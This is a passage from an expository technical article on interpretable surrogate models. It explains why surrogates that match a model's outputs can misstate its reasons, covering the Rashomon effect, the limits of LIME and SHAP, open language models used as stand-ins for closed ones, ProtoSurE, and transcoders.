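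A surrogate's weights can also be wrong even when all its decisions match the model's. Suppose a lender's model adds one third of a point for each of three conditions (a steady job, savings, and no missed payments) and approves anyone who meets at least two of them. A surrogate gives 0.49 points for the job, 0.49 for the savings and 0.02 for the payment record, and approves anyone with at least 0.51. The two models make the same decision for all eight possible combinations of conditions. But someone who read the surrogate's weights would conclude that missed payments hardly matter, even though the lender's model gives the payment record the same weight as each of the other conditions.

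The difference shows up in the scores. For an applicant with a job and savings but some missed payments, the target's score is 0.67 and the surrogate's is 0.98. Matching scores or probabilities is therefore a stricter test than matching classes.

Requiring a surrogate to match the model's responses to changed inputs is stricter still, unless the test already covers every possible input. The recalibrated naive Bayes model with the copied feature matched its target's probabilities but responded wrongly when someone changed only the copy. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes a similar series of increasingly strict tests for neural networks, which compare predictions, then responses when parts of the input are removed, and then the internal responses behind them.

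*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts all such tests into one formula. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper treats any explanation $e$ as a surrogate and measures its average error over a chosen set of questions about the target:

$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{target's answer to } q,\ \text{surrogate's answer to } q\big).$$

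A question might be "What class does this input get?" or "What happens to the output if this feature changes?", and $D$ measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the model's. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted surrogates has the lowest error. If some surrogate matches the model on every question, removing questions can increase the number of surrogates that match perfectly but cannot reduce it.

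Several surrogates can match the same model equally well for three main reasons: some inputs vary together, the analyst tests only some of the possible inputs, and different procedures can compute the same function.

### Inputs that vary together

Suppose two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal 1 in half of cases and agree in 98 percent of cases. The target outputs $x_1$ and the surrogate outputs $x_2$, so each ignores the input the other uses.

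| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Target | Surrogate | Share of the data | Share if varied independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 49% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49% | 25% |

The surrogate's fidelity is 98 percent on the data, although it uses none of the information the target uses. If an analyst varies the two inputs independently, fidelity falls to 50 percent, the same as guessing by coin flip. A small test might not reveal any problem, since a random sample of 50 cases from the data has a 36 percent chance of containing no disagreements.

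Surrogates that mix the two inputs are even harder to rule out. A surrogate $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ fits the target on the data with $R^2 = 1 - 0.08(1-w)^2$. Weighting the inputs equally ($w = 0.5$) gives 0.98, and putting all the weight on the wrong input, $x_2$ ($w = 0$), still gives 0.92. If the inputs were independent, the formula would be $1 - 2(1-w)^2$, and the two scores would fall to 0.5 and −1.

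Attributions computed from the target itself can have the same problem. When both inputs are 1, the target's output of 1 is 0.5 above its average, and SHAP divides that 0.5 between the inputs. If the analyst fills in an unknown $x_1$ with values that usually accompany the known $x_2$, learning $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.98. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be learned gives 0.26 for $x_1$ and 0.24 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets nearly half the credit even though the target ignores it. Filling in $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$ gives the correct split of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

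That correct split depends on what the target does with combinations that make up only 2 percent of the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines the extreme case, where two inputs always coincide, and proves that this version of SHAP can then reveal nothing about a target's behaviour on real cases, even for a simple class of step functions.

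The two-input example shows why. Let the inputs always agree, and let the target's output equal their shared value. Write $a$ for its output when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and $b$ for its output when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. For a case where both are 1, the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac14(1 + a - b), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac14(1 + b - a).$$

The credit can go entirely to $x_1$, entirely to $x_2$ or equally to both, depending only on outputs for cases that never occur.

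### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians have long faced the same difficulty when they fit models to nature. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, calls it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people tell very different stories about one incident. His simplest example is choosing the best five variables out of 30 for a linear formula. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman sketches three such formulas, which together contain 14 different variables out of a possible 15.

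Other kinds of model behave the same way. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes from this that researchers who model how data arise could not tell which model had generated the data.

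A surrogate is fitted to the target model's outputs instead of real-world outcomes. The analyst can often generate as many outputs as needed, which removes much of the instability that comes from small samples. But several interpretable models may still imitate a complicated target about equally well, each in a different way.

An analyst can report the range of such models instead of choosing one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all models in a chosen class whose average error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. They then measure how much each model in the set relies on a feature:

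$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{error after scrambling the feature}}{\text{error before scrambling}}.$$

Scrambling a feature means giving each case the feature's value from another, randomly chosen case. A reliance of 1 means scrambling leaves the model's error unchanged, and 2 means the error doubles. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, scrambling $x_2$ raises the error of the surrogate that uses it from 2 to 50 percent, a reliance of 25. The same scrambling would not change the error of a surrogate that used only $x_1$. If the analyst tolerates a 2 percent error, both surrogates belong to the set, and $x_2$ could be anything from irrelevant to the only feature that matters.

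Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they fitted flexible models, in effect surrogates, to the violence scores COMPAS gave 3,373 defendants in Florida. The Rashomon set contained the models whose error was at most about 10 percent higher than the reference model's.

| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range across the set | 95% interval for the range |
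|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

A surrogate that doesn't use race and sex can therefore match COMPAS nearly as well as one whose error grows by more than half without them. Someone who published only one surrogate could have argued either that COMPAS relies on race and sex or that it doesn't. Still, the highest reliance on race and sex in this sample is below the lowest reliance on the other three features, though the margin is thin and the intervals that allow for sampling error overlap.

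To extend that conclusion from the surrogates to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues explicitly assume that at least one good surrogate in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. Recorded scores alone can't confirm this.

The method is also hard to apply to more complicated surrogates. Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that Rashomon sets are difficult to compute for any non-trivial class of models.

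### Inputs that nobody tested

Even when features vary freely, a test that omits some inputs doesn't show how the target behaves on them. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs. If an analyst tests 1,000 of them, the target could give either class on each of the other 24, so $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, functions fit every result.

Most of those functions are too irregular for anyone to read. An analyst who considers only short decision trees may find just one that fits, even if the model being explained is not a short tree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the permitted surrogates as the main way to reduce this ambiguity. It also asks researchers to report the restriction as an assumption instead of presenting the remaining explanation as a discovery.

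Local surrogates restrict the tested inputs on purpose, and the size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation completely. Take the target $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ and explain its output at $x = 0$ with a straight line, fitted by least squares to all points within a distance $h$. The slope of the best line is

$$0.6h^2 - 3.$$

The slope of the best-fitting line is −2.4 for points within a distance of 1 and +2.4 for points within a distance of 3, because the function falls near zero and rises steeply further out. Although each line is the best possible for its neighbourhood, a reader would conclude from the first that increasing $x$ lowers the output and from the second that increasing $x$ raises it.

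Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that LIME, a common version of SHAP and six other popular methods all fit a simple model to the target in this way. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the mismatch. When two of them give different explanations, both may therefore be correct answers to different questions about the target.

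Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood unless the target is as simple as the surrogate. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any permitted surrogate can achieve. Every permitted surrogate, however good it is near one case, then has an error of at least $d$ on some input, so it does badly in any neighbourhood that includes that input. If the target belongs to the permitted class, $d$ is zero and the theorem no longer rules out a surrogate that is right everywhere.

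LIME can distort even a target that is a plain weighted sum. For data in tables, it divides each feature's range into boxes, usually four with equal shares of the data. It then describes each generated case only by whether its features fall in the same boxes as those of the case to be explained. A bandwidth sets how quickly a generated case loses influence as its distance grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients that LIME produces, on average, for a target that multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $a_j$. Their result is equivalent to

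$$\text{LIME's coefficient for } x_j = a_j \times \big(\text{average } x_j \text{ inside the box} - \text{average } x_j \text{ outside}\big),$$

where nearby cases count for more in both averages.

A feature that doesn't affect the target gets a coefficient of zero, but a feature that does can also get zero if the two averages are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the target $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight irrelevant features. With a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the target's own coefficients are equal in size. With a bandwidth of 0.53, $x_2$ disappeared from the explanation while $x_1$ remained.

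This change comes from the boxes and the weighting. Unlike the two slopes of the cubic, it doesn't correspond to anything in the target, which responds to $x_2$ equally strongly everywhere. Explanations of real models show similar sensitivity. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest's classification of a wine. Every coefficient was zero at a bandwidth of 0.1, and raising the bandwidth from the usual 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

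### How much one explanation can rule out

Günther and colleagues also ask what someone can learn from a local explanation that is calculated exactly. The person already knows the target's output for one case and the class of functions the target belongs to. An explanation is informative if it rules out some way the target might behave on other cases.

When the target could belong to a complicated class of models, many explanations rule out nothing about its outputs on other cases. A gradient gives the slope of the target's output at one point. If the target could be any differentiable function, it could bend within a tiny region around that point to produce any slope without changing its outputs on a finite set of other cases, so the slope is compatible with every pattern of outputs on those cases. SHAP fails similarly if the target could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough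 tree can isolate each of the other cases in its own small box.

This holds even for a sum of one-feature trees, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution to the output. Knowing what an age of 63 contributes doesn't limit what 62 or 64 might contribute if the tree for age can change abruptly between those values. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't solve the problem.

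Explanations become informative when the class of possible models is simple enough, such as trees of limited depth or functions whose slopes are limited in size and in how quickly they change. Some stronger explanations are informative even without such limits. For a tree of unlimited depth, a rule such as "everyone over 60 with this symptom gets the same prediction" is informative if it has no exceptions, but rules out nothing if it holds for only 95 percent of such people.

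These theorems concern what an explanation rules out with certainty. Someone who thinks abrupt changes are unlikely can still learn something from a slope, but the conclusion then depends partly on that belief. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying the missing information with the explanation, for example by reporting how stable the target's behaviour is near the case being explained.

### What querying the target can settle

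The comparison with naive Bayes fails when it comes to experiments. Naive Bayes usually models the world, where researchers can often observe only the cases that happen to occur. Doctors can't give a patient asthma to find out how it affects the risk from pneumonia while everything else stays the same. But anyone who can run a neural network can change "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in a patient's record and see the new output.

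An analyst can also check whether a surrogate matches its target on any input by running both models on it. The corresponding check for naive Bayes would need the true probabilities.

Such experiments can distinguish surrogates that fit the data equally well. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the target and surrogate have an 82 percent chance of agreeing on all ten cases drawn at random from the data. If the analyst instead sets the two inputs independently at random, that chance falls to 1 in 1,024. An analyst who already suspects the problem needs only one query, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Testing the 24 remaining inputs in the earlier example takes only 24 more queries.

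Researchers cannot always test a target on as many new cases as they want. Fisher and colleagues had only recorded scores for COMPAS, so they could not run it on new cases. Human experts can rate only a limited number of invented cases, and even a fast model usually has too many possible inputs to test them all.

Invented inputs can also fall outside the distribution of the target model's training data. A neural network may give a strange output for a record of a pregnant 90-year-old man, and a surrogate that fails to reproduce that output may still match the network well on real patients. The mismatch matters more if people might create the new combination of features themselves, as a loan applicant could.

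### Different steps for the same function

Querying the target on every possible input still leaves open which procedure it follows. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and at least two procedures give the right answer for all of them:

1. Check whether at least one input is true, check whether both are, and answer "yes" if the first check succeeds and the second fails.
2. Check whether only $x_1$ is true, check whether only $x_2$ is true, and answer "yes" if either check succeeds.

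An engineer can distinguish the two procedures by intervening inside the model. If both inputs are true and the engineer forces the "both are true" check to fail, a model that follows the first procedure will wrongly answer "yes". The second procedure has no such check to interfere with.

Even access to the internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or" with two internal layers of three units each. Many different parts of it could each reproduce its answers perfectly alone, and a single part often had several consistent interpretations.

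The researchers also tested two candidate procedures by intervention. They replaced an internal value with the value it takes on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed every test in the same network, each in more than one location. Four inputs allow few distinct interventions, so such ties are more likely. A larger network allows more interventions, but it also has many more places where a wrong procedure might happen to fit.

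*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many of these ties to overdetermination, where several internal pathways can each produce the output without the others. If a network has two such pathways, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so an engineer who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but the engineer has to think of testing them together.

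## How well do surrogates that match a model's outputs match its reasons?

Several research groups have measured how closely surrogates match both the outputs and the reasons of their target models. Agreement on reasons ranges from nearly perfect to almost none, depending on the target and on what each group counts as a reason.

### ShapGAP

Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, proposed a measure called ShapGAP. An analyst computes SHAP attributions for the target and for the surrogate on the same inputs, then averages the distance between the two lists:

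$$\text{ShapGAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{distance}\big(\phi^{\text{target}}(x_i),\ \phi^{\text{surrogate}}(x_i)\big).$$

The slides *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI* (Mariotti, 2023) offer two measures of the distance between a surrogate's attributions and the target's. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the proportions between attributions, so it is zero if the surrogate's attributions are all exactly half the target's.

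The earlier lending example shows what ShapGAP can add. The two models always make the same decision, but the lender's gives each of the three conditions a third of a point, while the surrogate gives them 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the conditions are independent and half of applicants meet each one, an applicant who meets all three has these attributions:

| | Job | Savings | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
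| Lender's score | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Surrogate's score | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.010 |

The L2 distance is about 0.19 and the cosine distance about 0.17, and both are the same for all the other applicants. So ShapGAP isn't zero, even though fidelity in decisions is perfect. This gap appears only if the analyst explains the models' scores. Their yes-or-no decisions are the same function of the inputs, so attributions for the decisions would be identical and ShapGAP would be zero.

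Mariotti and colleagues compared the measure with ordinary fidelity on health and finance data, and report that it reveals surrogates with high accuracy but unfaithful explanations. The measure has no natural cut-off, so it can show which of two surrogates has attributions closer to the target's, but not whether either is close enough to rely on.

ShapGAP also inherits the weaknesses of SHAP. In the earlier example, the target outputs $x_1$, the surrogate outputs $x_2$, and the two inputs agree in 98 percent of cases. When both inputs are 1, filling in unknown values independently of the known ones gives attributions of (0.5, 0) for the target and (0, 0.5) for the surrogate, an L2 distance of 0.71. Filling in values that usually occur with the known ones gives (0.26, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.26), a distance of 0.03. An analyst who used the second method would conclude that the two models had nearly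 the same reasons, even though they use no input in common.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) notes that for some models even exact SHAP scores mislead about which features have more influence, and it proposes a new definition that avoids the known failures.

SHAP can also be a weak guide to what happens inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's importance scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. The correlation was 0.26 when the scores came from a linear probe (a simple model that reads the features) and 0.28 when they came from a small neural network. SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effects in either case. The linear probe's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

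Surrogates can also be compared with one another, because if two of them rank the inputs differently, at most one ranking can match the target's. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares the SHAP rankings of several kinds of surrogate fitted to the Schelling model, a simulation in which residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The rankings fell into two clusters, apparently one for local models and one for global models. The researchers found the explanations useful but concluded that most described the surrogate rather than the simulation.

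### Targets whose reasons are known

A more direct test uses a target model simple enough to read, so an analyst can compare the explanation with the model's actual formula. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on a logistic regression and a decision tree, both trained on reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier used at most ten features for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them on average for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

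This is good evidence that a local surrogate can find the right inputs. But the score is recall, which counts how many of the true features appear in the explanation. It doesn't measure whether their weights are right.

A simpler method that changes one feature at a time did much worse on the decision tree than on the logistic regression, because changing a single feature often didn't change the tree's answer.

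LIME did far worse in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), which compares explanations with the actual contributions in a logistic regression on medical text. SHAP's list of important words matched the true list with two exceptions, while LIME's list shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" with the true list. The number of features may explain part of the difference from Ribeiro and colleagues' result, because LIME has many more candidates to sort through when a model can use any word in a long medical note than when it is limited to ten.

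One of SHAP's two mismatches may not be a mistake. In a weighted sum, a feature with value $x$ and weight $w$ contributes $wx$, while SHAP gives it

$$\phi = w\,(x - \text{average } x).$$

The true list included a marker that stands for any number in the text, but SHAP's list left it out. If nearly every note contains numbers, the marker adds a lot to each score but hardly distinguishes one note from another. Both lists could then be right, each under its own definition of "contribution."

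Later tests use more varied targets. In 2021, Riccardo Guidotti proposed generating artificial classifiers whose construction determines the correct explanations. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tests LIME, SHAP and permutation importance in a similar way, using 20 data sets and true importance scores for each prediction.

When a model is too complicated to read, researchers can add a feature with a known effect to the data and check whether the surrogate recovers that effect. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) uses boosted trees as a surrogate for a forecasting system that combines many models. The researchers added an artificial price feature, then computed SHAP attributions from the surrogate. The attributions had a correlation of 0.961 with the true effect, so the surrogate had recovered its direction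 and relative size.

That is one of the clearest cases of a surrogate giving a correct reason, but it is also a fairly easy test. It covers a single feature, and a correlation ignores differences in scale, which did occur here. An invented feature may also overlap little with the others, and surrogates most easily pick the wrong input when several inputs vary together.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

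A surrogate may also describe a model well for some people and badly for others. Suppose 90 percent of patients belong to one group and 10 percent to another, and a surrogate matches the model's output for 97 percent of the first group and 77 percent of the second. Its overall fidelity is 95 percent, but for almost a quarter of the smaller group it explains an output the model did not give.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in local and global surrogates. They fitted each surrogate to a black-box model and compared its fidelity across groups. The global surrogates were a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

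The gaps depended partly on how simple the surrogate was. For a neural network trained on the MIMIC hospital records, local explanations with fewer features had larger gaps between groups. The gaps for global surrogates also changed with the number of features, but without a steady pattern. A shorter explanation is easier to read, but it may leave out a feature that matters mostly for one group.

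The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority, so an auditor who checked only the smallest or most disadvantaged group could miss the largest gap.

If a surrogate matches a model's outputs less closely for one group than for others, that is a reason to doubt its explanations for that group. But equal fidelity across groups would not show that its explanations are equally good for all of them.

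### What a linear surrogate of a network leaves out

Eshbaugh studied a different mismatch, between a surrogate of a network and the patterns in the data that make the network accurate. His linearity score is the fidelity of the best linear surrogate $g$ to a network $f$:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f(x)-g(x))^2}{\text{variance of } f(x)}.$$

A score of 1 means that a weighted sum reproduces the network exactly. To test this score, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of $x\sin x$ for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network predicted them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line is flat and does no better than guessing the average.

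The insurance network described earlier has a linearity score of 0.92, but its surrogate missed the nonlinear part that made the network better than a linear formula.

The surrogate's $R^2$ against the true costs is harder to interpret. It was only 0.67, while a linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. If both formulas are least-squares fits on the same data, the gap of 0.11 must equal the part of the network's own error that is a linear function of the inputs. The network's total error is 0.13 on this scale, so a linear correction would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. That would be surprising, so some of the gap may come from differences between the training and test data or from details of the fitting.

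Eshbaugh's second real example uses California house prices. He trained the models on areas in the middle 80 percent of incomes and tested them there and at both extremes.

| Areas | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same in middle-income areas and the richest areas. The surrogate was less accurate than the network in middle-income areas but more accurate in the richest ones, where copying the network more closely would have meant copying more of its mistakes.

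These results concern structure in the data, so they don't show that the surrogates misdescribed the reasons for the networks' outputs. A linear surrogate could correctly describe how a network uses income and still be a poor guide to house prices.

### Can an open language model explain a closed one?

Outsiders can use many companies' language models but can't inspect how they work inside. Researchers therefore study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope the findings carry over. The open model serves as a surrogate that people can inspect, although it has billions of weights and is not simple.

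In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested this hope on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Most of the tests used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, they recorded each model's log-odds for one answer over the other:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}\mid x) - \log P(\text{no}\mid x).$$

They then removed one sentence at a time and defined each sentence's attribution as the resulting change in log-odds. If a model's log-odds are 3 with the whole prompt and 1 without the fourth sentence, that sentence has an attribution of 2. This measures the model's actual response to a changed input, so it avoids SHAP's problem of filling in unknown values.

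The method needs the probabilities of possible answers, which the Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide. The study's closed models were therefore GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all older than the current leading models.

The table gives the median squared correlation, $r^2$, across pairs of models. A separate test removed single words, using a sample of 10,000.

| Compared between two models | Sentences removed | Words removed |
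|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | .718 | .719 |
| Attributions | .451 | .168 |
| Average attention to each part of the text | .904 | .801 |
| One model's attention with the other's attributions | .002 | .002 |

For sentences, every pair of models agreed less on attributions than on answers. The closest pair was two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, with agreement of .956 on answers and .826 on attributions. At the other extreme, the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwen models.

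Random variation in the measurements explains little of the shortfall. Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements five times and estimated that agreement on attributions could have reached at least .913. The median agreement was .451, far below that level but well above the chance level of .175, which they measured by shuffling the attributions.

Similar attention weights can be poor evidence that two models work the same way, though researchers sometimes rely on them. These weights determine how much a language model draws on each part of the text as it processes another part. The open models here had very similar attention patterns, but those patterns explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in which sentences affected the answer.

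A look inside the open models helps explain this. Removing a sentence shifts a model's internal representation of the prompt, $z$, by some amount $\Delta z$. The log-odds depend only on one direction in that representation, $v$, which separates "yes" from "no", so the attribution is

$$\Delta \ell = \lVert\Delta z\rVert \,\lVert v\rVert \cos(\Delta z, v).$$

The open models agreed closely on the size of the shift (median $r^2$ of .843), but much less on how far it went towards "yes" or "no" (.201). When the researchers removed single words, agreement on direction fell to .019. The same sentence can therefore strongly affect two models but move their answers by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

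### Holding the correct answer fixed

Much of the .718 comes from both models answering correctly, so the gap between .718 and .451 only partly reflects the models reaching the same conclusions for different reasons.

Consider two models whose log-odds average +2 when the correct answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". Each model also has random variation with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the other's. Among questions with the same correct answer, their log-odds have no correlation at all. But if the two kinds of question are equally common and the analyst pools them, the correlation is

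$$r = \frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2} = 0.8, \qquad r^2 = 0.64.$$

Attributions don't get this boost. Each is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the shared +2 or −2 cancels out.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | .498 | .428 |
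| Correct answer is "no" | .407 | .429 |
| "Yes", and both models right | .214 | .559 |
| "No", and both models right | .197 | .508 |

The gap narrows mainly because agreement on log-odds falls, while agreement on attributions barely changes. The gap reverses in the last two rows, but this may be partly due to the selection. Requiring both models to be right keeps only log-odds on the correct side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows as a diagnostic to report alongside the pooled results.

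The models thus agree well on which answer is right, but only moderately on how confident to be and which sentences matter. The .451 remains the more relevant figure for anyone using an open model to explain a closed one. It means more than half of the variation in one model's attributions is unrelated to the other's.

The pattern extends beyond BoolQ. Across seven test settings, pooled agreement on answers exceeded agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. All seven settings used tasks with a few fixed answers, so the results don't show what happens when models write freely. Removing text can also leave an odd prompt, and removing one of two sentences that give the same evidence may have no effect.

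An open model can still be a good guide to another model's reasons in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one part of the text most strongly supported GPT-4o's answer, Qwen named the right sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for guessing and 63 percent for choosing by word overlap. In the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its explanation was reliable.

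### ProtoSurE

Instead of borrowing an existing model, researchers can train a more readable surrogate on a language model's answers. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, do this for text classification with a method they call ProtoSurE. It has three steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and turn each one into a list of numbers with an existing text encoder.
2. Measure how similar each sentence is to a set of prototypes, each of which a typical sentence from the training data illustrates.
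3. Multiply the similarities by learned weights and add up the results for each class.

In one hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. The prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. A reader can easily follow this sum but not the encoder, which is itself a neural network.

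ProtoSurE gave the same class as its target 89.6 percent of the time, averaged over four open language models and four data sets. It also needed few examples. On the hotel reviews, it agreed with Llama-3.1-8B 96.5 percent of the time after 128 examples and 98.4 percent after 1,024.

As well as measuring agreement, Wei and colleagues tested explanations by deleting the sentences each ranked highest and measuring how far the target's probability for its original answer fell. They published detailed results for three of the open models on all four data sets. In all twelve combinations, deleting the sentences ranked highest by ProtoSurE caused a larger drop than deleting those ranked highest by SHAP or three other attribution methods, though the size of the drop ranged from 0.2 to 31.7 percentage points. A surrogate can therefore identify important sentences better than methods that compute attributions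 from the target directly.

A stricter test compares the whole ranking of sentences with the effect of deleting each one. ProtoSurE's average correlation was only 0.10, slightly above the best rival's 0.09. On film reviews, it matched Llama-3.1-8B's answers 93.5 percent of the time, but the correlation was −0.035.

Higher fidelity didn't go with better rankings either. Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between agreement in answers and the ranking score was about −0.5. This doesn't support using fidelity as a substitute for testing the reasons, but the combinations are too few and the data sets too different to show that fidelity makes explanations worse.

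The results for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, were weaker still. On hotel reviews, ProtoSurE beat every rival on every test, but deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the model's probability by only half a percentage point, and its ranking score was −0.24. Reviews often repeat the same opinion, so a model's output may not depend on any particular sentence. In that case, the deletion test can't easily distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

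Wei and colleagues train ProtoSurE on the target's answers and also on attributions that show which words mattered to those answers. Adding the attributions raised agreement by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The attribution method they chose traces signals back through the target's attention layers, so it requires access to the model's internals.

The readable part of ProtoSurE also limits which reasons it can express. It scores each sentence separately and adds the results, so it cannot show that one sentence changes the meaning of another. A guest might write, "The brochure promised spotless rooms. Ours was nothing like that." A language model can read the two sentences together, but ProtoSurE would probably count the first as praise for cleanliness. If the second sentence received a large enough negative score, ProtoSurE would still match the model's verdict.

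## Do interpretable replacements for parts of a neural network follow the same steps?

A surrogate fitted only to a model's final outputs gives little evidence about the steps in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to capture those steps by building interpretable surrogates for individual layers. Each surrogate has to reproduce what its own layer computes, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the room for a different procedure.

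### What a transcoder replaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. Most layers have an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

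A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP, with only a few of its units active at a time. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explored transcoders in 2024 as a way to trace how one readable unit affects the next. A transcoder models a computation because it predicts the layer's output from its input, whereas the older sparse autoencoder only re-describes a layer's activity in more readable units. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that he had underappreciated how radical the change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was. A readable description of a layer's activity is valid however that activity arose, but a substitute for the computation can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism.

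Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic uses, the cross-layer transcoder. Its units read from one layer and can write to that layer's output and to the output of every later layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the list of numbers that reaches layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activity of that layer's units, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's true output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets a unit to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes

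$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

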